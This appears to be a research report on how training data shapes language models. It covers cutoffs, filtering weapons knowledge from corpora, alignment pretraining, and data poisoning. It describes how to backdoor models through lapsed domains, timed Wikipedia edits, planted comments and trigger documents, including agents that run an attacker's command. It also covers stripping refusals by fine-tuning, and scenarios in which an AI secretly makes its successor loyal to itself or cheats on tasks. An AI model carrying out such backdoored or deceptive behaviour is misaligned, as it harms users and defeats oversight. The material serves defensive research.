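which is lowest at *p* = 0.95. A model that has learned these pages perfectly will still usually name the wrong mayor, unless something in the question or the surrounding text points to the later date. For this fact, the cutoff is effectively earlier than mid-2024, even though the corpus contains the right answer.

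Language models are worse at predicting text written after their training data ends. *Mind the Gap* (2021) compared models trained only on older news with models whose training text included the test period. On German news, the outdated model's perplexity was 15% higher, and the gap widened as the test articles got newer, especially for names.

In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of the cutoffs. They collected monthly versions of the same Wikipedia articles and computed a model's perplexity on each version. The model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month whose versions it predicts best. The method works without access to the training text because it uses only the model's probabilities.

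The effective cutoffs often differed from the dates that developers had published. Cheng and colleagues searched open corpora for the reasons and found two. New Common Crawl snapshots contain a lot of old text, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites. Duplicate removal doesn't catch these copies, because an article that editors have revised for three years is no longer similar enough to its old version to count as a duplicate. A developer can therefore add the newest Wikipedia to a corpus and still train mostly on older wording.

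*Lüshi-1840* describes its probe as a measure of how much of a given year's record a model was trained on. This is a more accurate way to think about any model's cutoff than as a single date. The amount of training text varies by year and subject, and near the cutoff it declines faster for some subjects than for others.

### Rare facts and limited room

Models learn rarely mentioned facts badly, and recent events are one example. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted how many training documents mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of the questions that had around ten such documents, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. The researchers also trained a new model without the relevant documents for some questions, and it did worse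 on those questions. So the number of documents causes at least part of the difference in accuracy, even if questions about popular subjects are also easier.

The Olmo models show something similar. Ettinger and colleagues tested Olmo 3.1 Think, a later version of the larger model that reasons before it answers, on two sets of questions. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, but 30.9% on PopQA, which asks for short facts about people, places and works, many of them obscure. Guessing earns 25% on MMLU and almost nothing on PopQA, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. The previous generation, OLMo 2, scored lower on MMLU, at 77.1%, but higher on PopQA, at 37.2%. Two other open models with 70 billion weights, more than twice as many as Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 32% and 34% on PopQA. Better training has made the Olmo models much better at exams without teaching them more obscure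 facts.

One reason may be limited storage capacity. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store by training it on random strings of bits. Random strings have no pattern, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. If a 1,000-bit string can be encoded in 400 bits using the trained model's predictions, the model must have stored the other 600. The researchers added strings until the total amount stored stopped rising, then divided that total by the number of weights, which gave about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-type models.

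Applied to the larger Olmo 3 model, this gives

32 billion × 3.6 bits = 115 billion bits, or about 14 gigabytes.

The Allen Institute drew its training mix from a pool that contains 36.5 terabytes of cleaned web text, about 2,500 times the size of the model. The pool has 9.7 billion documents, so the model has room for an average of 12 bits from each, or roughly one and a half characters.

The model therefore can't contain a copy of the web, or even of most of its training text. It can still reproduce particular passages word for word, mainly those that appeared many times in that text, because its capacity isn't divided equally among passages.

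The comparison is a much weaker guide to how many facts a model can hold, because most of the bytes in a web page aren't facts. They come from grammar, repetition and choices of wording, and a model that has learned English can predict most of them without storing them. If a good model needs 0.7 bits for each byte of web text, 36.5 terabytes shrinks to about 3.2, which is over 200 times the model's capacity rather than 2,500 times. A fact such as a birth date within a given century takes only about 15 bits, so 14 gigabytes could in principle hold more than seven billion of them. No real model gets near that, because the same weights also have to store languages, programming and everything else.

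The figure of 3.6 bits comes from models with at most about 1.5 billion weights and from data that looks nothing like prose, so it is only a rough estimate for a model with 32 billion weights. Even if it is wrong by a factor of ten, the text is far too big to fit in the model.

### Search and the current date

A search tool gets around both limits, because the pages it finds become part of the text that the model is continuing. Once that text includes a page naming the new mayor, the model will give that name a high probability, despite the 95 old pages in its training data. The weights don't change, so the model has to look the fact up again in the next conversation. Search helps with rare facts as much as with recent ones, because one good page in the text being continued affects the model's answer more than ten among billions in the corpus.

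Without search, a model can only infer the current year from its training text. Its estimate tends to be too early, because the last months before the cutoff are thinly covered and because people use a model long after its text was collected. Olmo 3's newest pages were already eleven months old when the Allen Institute released the model in November 2025. A model that treats the last well-covered year as the present will get people's ages wrong, recommend software that has since been replaced, and describe a past election as upcoming.

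Developers usually give the model today's date in the hidden instructions at the start of each conversation. An offline computer can do this as easily as a connected one. The model can then infer that its training text is a year or two old, but not what has happened since.

Telling the model the date doesn't always work, either. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 and couldn't get it to accept that the year was 2025. When he showed it news articles, it responded that he had faked them. He had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he turned it on, the model used it and accepted the date.

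The search tool can use a copy of the web stored alongside the model instead of the live internet. Some developers now do this during training. The tool then can't find anything published after the copy was made.

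## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the corpus

The 1913 and 1930 models contain little information about later events because researchers filtered their training text by date. Some developers now try to filter by subject instead, usually to remove knowledge that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

Developers commonly train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but this safeguard leaves the knowledge in the weights. Anyone with the weights, whether published or stolen, can remove the refusals by fine-tuning (training the model a little further on text of their choice), usually in a few hundred steps. Removing the refusals helps an attacker much less if the model never learned the dangerous material.

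### The Deep Ignorance filter

The most detailed public test of this idea comes from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, and the models differed only in what a filter had removed from the corpus.

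The researchers used WMDP-Bio rather than real weapons instructions. WMDP-Bio is a public multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless in themselves but close to what a weapons maker would need. It comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects.

The filter has two stages:

1. A language model extracted key terms from those papers, about 6,000 in all according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the study. Software searches every document for the terms and passes any document with fewer than two of them. This clears about 92% of the pretraining documents.
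2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, reads the rest and separates documents on the dangerous subjects from those that merely mention a pathogen.

Filtering added less than 1% to the computing used for training, because the word search needs almost none and the classifier runs on only about one document in twelve.

The "strong" filter skips the second stage and discards everything the word search flags. The "weak" filter does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier in midtraining. The team topped up each filtered corpus so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

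A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest of the four answers, while random guessing should score 25%. The team therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. It also made a completion version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the choices side by side and the answer with the highest probability under the model counts as its choice.

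| Filter | Documents removed (pretraining / midtraining) | Dangerous knowledge, multiple choice | Dangerous knowledge, completion | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 8.4% / 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 8.4% / 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the completion version, the strong filter lowered the model's score to the level of guessing. On multiple choice, the two filters removed only 40% to 50% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, perhaps because test-taking skill still helps on some questions. General scores barely changed. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one test of predicting a passage's last word, so the increase probably isn't a real benefit of filtering.

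### Training the knowledge back in

To test how long the effect of filtering would last, the team fine-tuned the models on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved, but EleutherAI reports that they still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model. The team also applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous text, to an unfiltered model. Its scores returned to the unfiltered level after a small amount of the same fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid much of the circuit breaking, but the filtered models learned nothing about pathogens from it.

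In a University of Oxford (2025) announcement, co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That is an overstatement, because the scores did rise. The paper's wording is more careful, and it acknowledges that 300 million tokens is not very much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret the same experiment as recovering the lost performance, and estimate that one such run costs about $50 in processor rental.

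O'Brien and colleagues reply that good training text is the scarce resource. The WMDP papers and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly hazardous documents would probably be harder to assemble. This is a fair point about laboratory know-how that few people have written down, but it is weaker for material that is already public, as most protein and genome data are.

The team also tried teaching the models falsehoods. It had Anthropic's Claude rewrite the papers to include errors, then mixed the rewritten papers into the midtraining data. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions, possibly because the rewritten papers still exposed the models to the vocabulary.

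### What the model can read, it can use

Filtering facts about pathogens out of the corpus still leaves the model able to read a scientific paper. The researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each easy to answer with the abstract. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt.

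A model trained without dangerous knowledge and run on a disconnected machine lacks that knowledge until somebody pastes in a paper. A model with live search can fetch the paper itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the paper too, so the model adds little. That seems right when the model looks up one fact, but less so when it can find, compare and explain fifty papers to a novice.

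Combining the filter with circuit breaking also made the models bad at using supplied text, but none of them withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract. The filtered models' ability to use supplied text could even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could leave the dangerous knowledge out of the model and give vetted biologists access to a separate database.

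### Filters at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared six ways of detecting documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They chose a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, ran it over the whole corpus, and trained pairs of models, one with the flagged documents and one without.

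The filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because it counts only the part above guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33.

Scores on prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly. The effect is somewhat smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, where the same calculation gives 42% for the strong filter on multiple choice, though the two studies used different questions. Anthropic's unfiltered model was also barely better than guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning or prompting would restore the removed knowledge.

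The best detector on the researchers' test documents was a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a definition of harmful content. But adding it as a second check failed, and a model trained on the resulting corpus did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. Claude had written the test documents, which may not have resembled real web pages closely enough. A developer therefore has to train a model to find out whether a filter works, because the classifier's accuracy alone isn't enough to tell.

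In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. It reported that it had filtered the pretraining text for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing filters from GPT-4o. It also cut several biology datasets by about half.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After training both models not to refuse, they found similar scores on biology and concluded that the reduction "did not have a substantial effect". They also trained gpt-oss to search the web during biology tasks, because earlier OpenAI work had found that browsing substantially raises scores on such tests.

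This result is unsurprising because halving a dataset is a weak intervention. In the trivia study by Kandpal and colleagues, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. At that rate, halving the documents would lower accuracy by about 3 points. The comparison with o4-mini provides little evidence about the filter for hazardous text, since the paper doesn't report whether o4-mini's corpus went through the same filter.

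EleutherAI complained in 2025 that developers who mention such filters don't disclose how the filters work, how much they remove, or what difference they make. OpenAI's comparison partly shows what difference filtering made for gpt-oss.

### Missed passages

No filter finds everything. If a corpus holds 100,000 documents on a subject and the filter catches 99% of them, a thousand remain. Some of these will be pages mostly about something else. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English pages, but it still picked up some French from short quotations in them.

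In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) cite that case as a reason to filter individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology. A classifier marks the medical words in each document. In the stricter version, the software replaces those words with a placeholder and never trains the model to predict them. The model still learns from the rest of the document.

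They measured the effect as a loss of computing. If a model trained on filtered text predicts medical papers only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing, the filter has caused a thirtyfold slowdown on medicine. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, removing whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold, and removing tokens caused one of more than 7,000-fold. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

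Errors in the classifier weakened the filter considerably. Rathi and Radford found that if the training run is large enough, a developer can compensate by lowering the threshold for removal, which catches more medical text but also more harmless text.

### Deduction from neighbouring science

A model might also use the remaining data to infer what the filter removed. The clearest evidence comes from models of proteins and genomes, which learn from biological sequences much as language models learn from text.

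Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models without any viral proteins or their close relatives. They then fine-tuned the largest, with 3 billion weights, on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins. Its predictions for viral proteins improved, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model on one set of tests and 33% on another. So non-viral data supplied part of the missing ability, although an unfiltered model with the same extra training still did better.

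When the researchers removed only some families of viruses from the training data, their 650-million-weight models became worse mainly at those families. Learning about other viruses did not make up for the loss.

The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) nevertheless reports that a simple formula fitted to Evo 2's internal activity could predict the effects of viral mutations, and even virulence, about as well as a model trained without the filter. Fitting the formula takes labelled examples, which supply part of the information, but what was left out of the corpus is still clearly a poor guide to what someone can get out of this model.

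Whether language models can work out knowledge that was filtered from their training data is mostly an open question. WMDP and the medical exams largely test whether a model remembers facts, and the models in the controlled experiments were too weak for many-step reasoning. A filter could pass all of these tests and still fail with a model good enough at chemistry to derive a missing step.

### Whether filtering works in larger models

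In experiments so far, filtering has slowed learning more in larger models, even though they might be expected to need fewer examples and so to learn more from whatever a filter missed. Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown grew with every increase in model size, and Maiwald and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Roland and colleagues that found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion weights.

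In the protein models, the gap grew because the unfiltered models gained more from size. Between 8 million and 3 billion weights, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models at predicting viral mutations, but 99% as much on other proteins.

The evidence on reversing the filter is less consistent. Training the largest protein model on the excluded viruses restored its performance for less than $80. Larger protein models cost more to restore and needed more tokens, even as a share of pretraining. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models instead needed a smaller share. In both cases, the cost is trivial compared with that of building the model. The cost might become a real obstacle for much larger models, but nobody has published a controlled test on one. The protein study also trained only one model of each kind, so some of the differences between sizes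 may be due to chance.

### Useful knowledge that goes too

Most of what the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed was harmless. At its normal threshold, the classifier removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the word search had flagged. The rest of the flagged documents presumably include much ordinary medicine and microbiology.

The general tests might not reveal the loss. The team's measure of harmless biology covers high-school and college questions but leaves out virology and medical genetics, because those overlap too much with the knowledge the team was trying to remove. In these subjects it may be impossible to fully separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge, since a doctor treating an outbreak needs some of the same facts as a person planning one.

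Filtering can also make a model harder to control. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model whose training data had whole documents removed refused ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions. The model whose data had individual tokens removed did much better, and refused health questions at twice the rate of an unfiltered model given the same training.

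The method works on any subject, so a government could use it to remove mentions of a massacre or an opposition movement. *Position* (2026) raises this objection to filters and other safety techniques. If somebody filters a public corpus, every developer who trains on it inherits the gap, perhaps without knowing. Publishing the filter's rules would help outsiders notice the gap. For weapons, though, a full list of what a developer removed would also help people find the dangerous material, so O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs.

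### Text about AI itself

Chen and colleagues suggest also removing research papers that describe how an AI could deceive or sabotage the people who run it. Web crawls contain plenty of writing about AI, from these papers to descriptions of films about murderous computers. A chatbot begins as a predictor of text about "an AI assistant", so it might come to behave like the AIs in those texts. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the developers' intentions.

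*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with four models of the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*. The first was the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model with a new midtraining stage. The second was trained without most discussion of AI, after a list of blocked words was used to remove 9.3% of the pretraining documents. The third and fourth were trained on the unfiltered text plus millions of synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These included news stories, research papers and science fiction about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

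Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 questions from books, articles and podcasts about AI safety. Each question gives the model a situation and two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held out the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover.

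| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random between the two options would give 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% doesn't show a strong tendency to misbehave. The extra bad examples only raised this to about 50% and had no effect in the other situations. The good examples had a very large effect, which extended to the other situations. Removing text about AI also helped, but much less than adding the good examples.

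The difference persisted after later training. The researchers gave all four models the same further training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one trained on good examples chose it 9% of the time. Oddly, the model trained on bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one, possibly because later training can more easily suppress a behaviour that the model has learned to recognise.

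A developer may not need to train a new model from scratch. The researchers took a finished model trained on unfiltered data and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them good examples. After the later stages of training, it made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on such examples throughout. The different ways of adding good examples lowered the average score across seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

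These are small models answering short questions, and much of the effect could be specific to that format. The synthetic documents included thousands for each question they covered, and they explained why the AI chose one action over the other. Even the questions they didn't cover came from the same AI writer and offered the same kind of choice between two actions. The later training left out reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily. The researchers also found that good examples did not protect a model against "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

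Work on Anthropic's models suggests that good answers to short questions may not carry over to real tasks. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that had learned to cheat on tasks also began to misbehave more widely. Ordinary safety training made them behave in chats, but they still misbehaved when they worked as agents. Training on documents that broke the link between cheating and being a bad AI removed the wider misbehaviour, which supports the broader idea that a model's behaviour depends on what it has read about such behaviour.

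The same paper reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, worries about what happens if a more capable model comes to group itself with superhuman AI. It may then draw on what people have written about superhuman AI, which is darker than what they have written about chatbots. None of the models that Tice and colleagues trained was capable enough to test this.

Filtering seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text from a corpus found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn a precise scientific fact from a few documents, which a filter can find, while a tendency such as rudeness or compliance needs no precise knowledge and can arise from almost any text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds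 filtering more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

Adding text may change a model's behaviour more than removing text does, and in these experiments it was enough for the added text to make up 1% of the corpus. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could add text to make a model worse, but note that their bad examples had far less effect than their good ones.

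## Planting harmful text in a snapshot

In the experiments with stories about good and bad AI, the researchers added the text to their own corpus. Outsiders can add text too, because a crawler saves whatever a page contains. Data poisoning means planting material in a corpus so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants.

An air gap doesn't protect against planted text, because the developer's staff copy that text into the cluster with the rest of the snapshot and later copy out the weights it has influenced.

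Most of the research concerns backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and then does something the attacker chose. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the model passes them.

### Pages that change after someone lists them

Hundreds of papers had studied how poisoned data affects a model, but most assumed that an attacker could get it into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether that assumption was realistic.

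The researchers began with ten collections of images. To avoid storage costs and copyright trouble, the makers of such collections often publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. But domain names are leased, and when an owner stops paying, somebody else can take over the name and serve different pictures from the listed addresses. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the maker of the list and the later user see different pictures at the same addresses.

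Buying enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million pictures, would have cost $60. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, when 0.1% of its pictures were already on lapsed domains that cost less than $1,000 in total. The researchers bought a few domains from each list, served no pictures, and logged the requests. In six months they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out this attack.

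An attacker needed even less than 0.01%. In a private copy of LAION-400M, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the collection, for each error they wanted to cause. The model trained on this copy mislabeled the chosen picture in 60% of cases. In a similar test, a safety filter flagged harmless pictures as indecent in 90% of cases.

The remedy is a cryptographic hash, which changes if anyone alters the file at all. The collection's maker publishes a hash for each picture, and the downloading software discards any picture whose hash doesn't match. Six of the ten collections adopted this, and Carlini and colleagues added the check to the most popular downloading tool.

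Checking pictures against their original hashes discards many harmless ones, because websites resize and re-encode pictures for ordinary reasons. In one collection of 3.3 million pictures from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so requiring an exact match would discard 62% of the pictures still online. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more, but an attacker can design a picture to fool it. Three large collections that came out after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

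A developer who trains on saved pages mostly avoids this problem, since later changes to a live page don't affect the saved copy. Hashes are still useful for an offline cluster, because staff can compare them before and after a delivery to check that nobody altered the files on the way. A matching hash shows only that the data haven't changed since somebody computed the original hash, so this check won't detect a page that was already poisoned when the crawler saved it.

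### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves whatever an article contained when it was copied. Wikipedia made its snapshots on a published schedule and copied the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when it would copy most articles. In an attack they call frontrunning, someone edits an article just before that moment, so the edit needs to survive only briefly.

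The researchers estimated from 18 months of past edits that an attacker could have planted changes in 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers made no edits, and they expect Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and bans on abusive users would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

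Researchers have proposed two defenses. The first is to copy the articles in random order over a whole day. If editors take 2.5 hours to undo a bad edit, the chance of copying the article during that time is 2.5/24, so about 90% of such edits would miss the snapshot, assuming the attacker doesn't keep putting them back. The second is to hold the snapshot for a day and apply the corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would leave a fifth as many in the snapshot as a five-minute delay.

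Both changes work less well for articles and languages with few editors, and neither catches an edit that looks correct to a human reader. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report that Wikipedia changed its procedure.

Common Crawl is harder to protect because it has no editors who would remove planted text if given time. Anyone who owns a website can leave the text there for as long as they like. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting information only if it appears on many sites. That would make an attack more expensive, but it would also discard rare facts, which models already learn badly.

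Even an attacker who replaced every word in 6.5% of the Wikipedia text in Dolma 3 would change only 163 million tokens, less than 0.003% of the mix. Whether that is enough to poison a language model depends on how much harmful text an attack requires, and on whether that amount grows with the size of the corpus.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, typically 0.1%. This would make large models fairly safe, since 0.1% of a huge corpus is a lot of text to plant. In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch.

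The researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, giving eight combinations of model and corpus. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the corpus, and they ran each setup three times.

The researchers chose a harmless behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger phrase, which they could measure during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. They had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A rise in perplexity of 50 means the text is visibly degraded.

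With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250 or 500 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model 250 of them made up

(250 × 1,680) / 260 billion = 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%

of the training text, or about one token in 620,000. A fixed share of 0.1% would have required far more:

| Weights | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
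|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text made no difference to the attack. A developer therefore can't counter the harmful text by collecting more text, and a larger crawl gives an attacker more pages in which to plant it.

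Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. Another likely reason is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, a made-up phrase. Only the attacker's documents show what follows it, so clean pages don't counteract them, however many there are. In the example of the town with a new mayor, 95 outdated pages outweighed 5 correct ones because all 100 answered the same question. An attacker who wanted a model to name the wrong capital of France would likewise have to counteract a great many pages that name the right one.

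General damage to a model does depend on the share of bad text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found this in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* by training models on increasingly corrupted text.

The result held for a second harmless behaviour, switching from English to German. It also held when the researchers fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples were needed. Anthropic's summary limits the finding to simple backdoors and "low-stakes behaviors". The study didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later stages that turn a model into a product. However, further training on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor.

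### More harmful behaviour, and later training

Harder behaviours seem to require more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) studied backdoors that make an AI agent secretly use one of its tools. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights, the number of poisoned examples again mattered, rather than their share of the training set. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the set, and it became common only at about 1,000 or more.

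The most worrying result so far is in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), published a year after the 250-document study by some of the same researchers. The team trained models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer, through example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The poison was meant to plant a backdoor that would make the agent run the attacker's chosen command on the user's machine.

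They tried two kinds of trigger. One was ordinary text that could occur in the user's own request. The other was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. After all the clean training, the agents issued the harmful command on this share of test prompts:

| Weights | Ordinary text in the request | Rare string placed by an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
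| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any attempt contained the command. A 92.7% success rate on this measure could mean an average of only about 8% per attempt, which is still serious for an agent that people use thousands of times a day. On comparable prompts without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on general tests.

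These results took about 500,000 planted documents. When the researchers cut the number to 2,500 for the largest model, the success rate with the rare string fell from 20% to 1.4%. Both figures come from single runs, which is why the 20% differs from the three-run average of 10.5% in the table. Another run with twenty times as much planted text as the 2,500 documents scored only 0.8%. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. So 250 documents is not a general threshold, and nobody has shown that so few could plant a dangerous action.

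The effect grew with model size in every configuration. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but the largest model they tested has 4 billion weights. The 13-billion-weight model from 2025 is still the largest in any of these pretraining experiments.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. The researchers used no trigger and tried to make models prefer one company to another, such as Citroën to Renault. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, a model of 1.3 billion weights favoured the chosen company in 71.5% of comparisons after pretraining, against 52.5% for a clean model. Ordinary instruction training then removed most of the difference, leaving 54.0% against 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

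The two studies differ in too many ways to say why their results differ. One possibility is that a preference shows up in everyday answers, where later training can change it, while a backdoor doesn't show up during that training because the clean examples don't contain its trigger.

### How much planted text gets through

Graf and colleagues also measured how much text planted in public comments would reach a real corpus. They posted nothing. They took saved pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot, replaced existing comments with their own, and ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters. About 3.4% of pages had comments. The software that extracts text kept the planted comment on 71.9% of those, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed all the filters:

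0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%.

For comparison, all of Wikipedia is 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison is loose because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, most of which never reach the corpus. The 0.13% is also based on the assumption that a comment appears on every page with a comment section, but real sites block a lot of spam.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. Only about 6,300 of those pages would have comments, and Graf and colleagues consider the job feasible with automated posting. But their comments averaged 38 words, perhaps 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 tokens for each document in the 2025 study, so 250 comments might have no effect.

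The filters removed the planted comments only slightly more often than genuine ones, 7.2% of which got through. The filters score whole pages, so a short comment hardly changes the score of a good article. Removing duplicates made no difference.

### What filters and source records miss

A filter for planted documents would have a harder task than one for weapons knowledge. A model learns a weapons subject badly even if the filter misses 1% of the relevant pages, but a filter that catches 99% of 25,000 planted documents leaves 250, which could still be enough for the attack to work. The planted documents in the agent study were varied, ordinary-looking prose, so a filter had no standard format to look for.

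Some developers have an AI rewrite web pages before training, which partly defends against planted text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two thirds of the false claims, because a good rewrite preserves what a page claims.

Developers can also judge text by where it came from. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing successive snapshots to find comments that have just appeared. These measures would catch some attacks, though most new comments are harmless. The training data would also contain less of the informal explanation and discussion that Dolma 3's quality classifier was built to favour. The measures would do little against an attacker who publishes on their own website.

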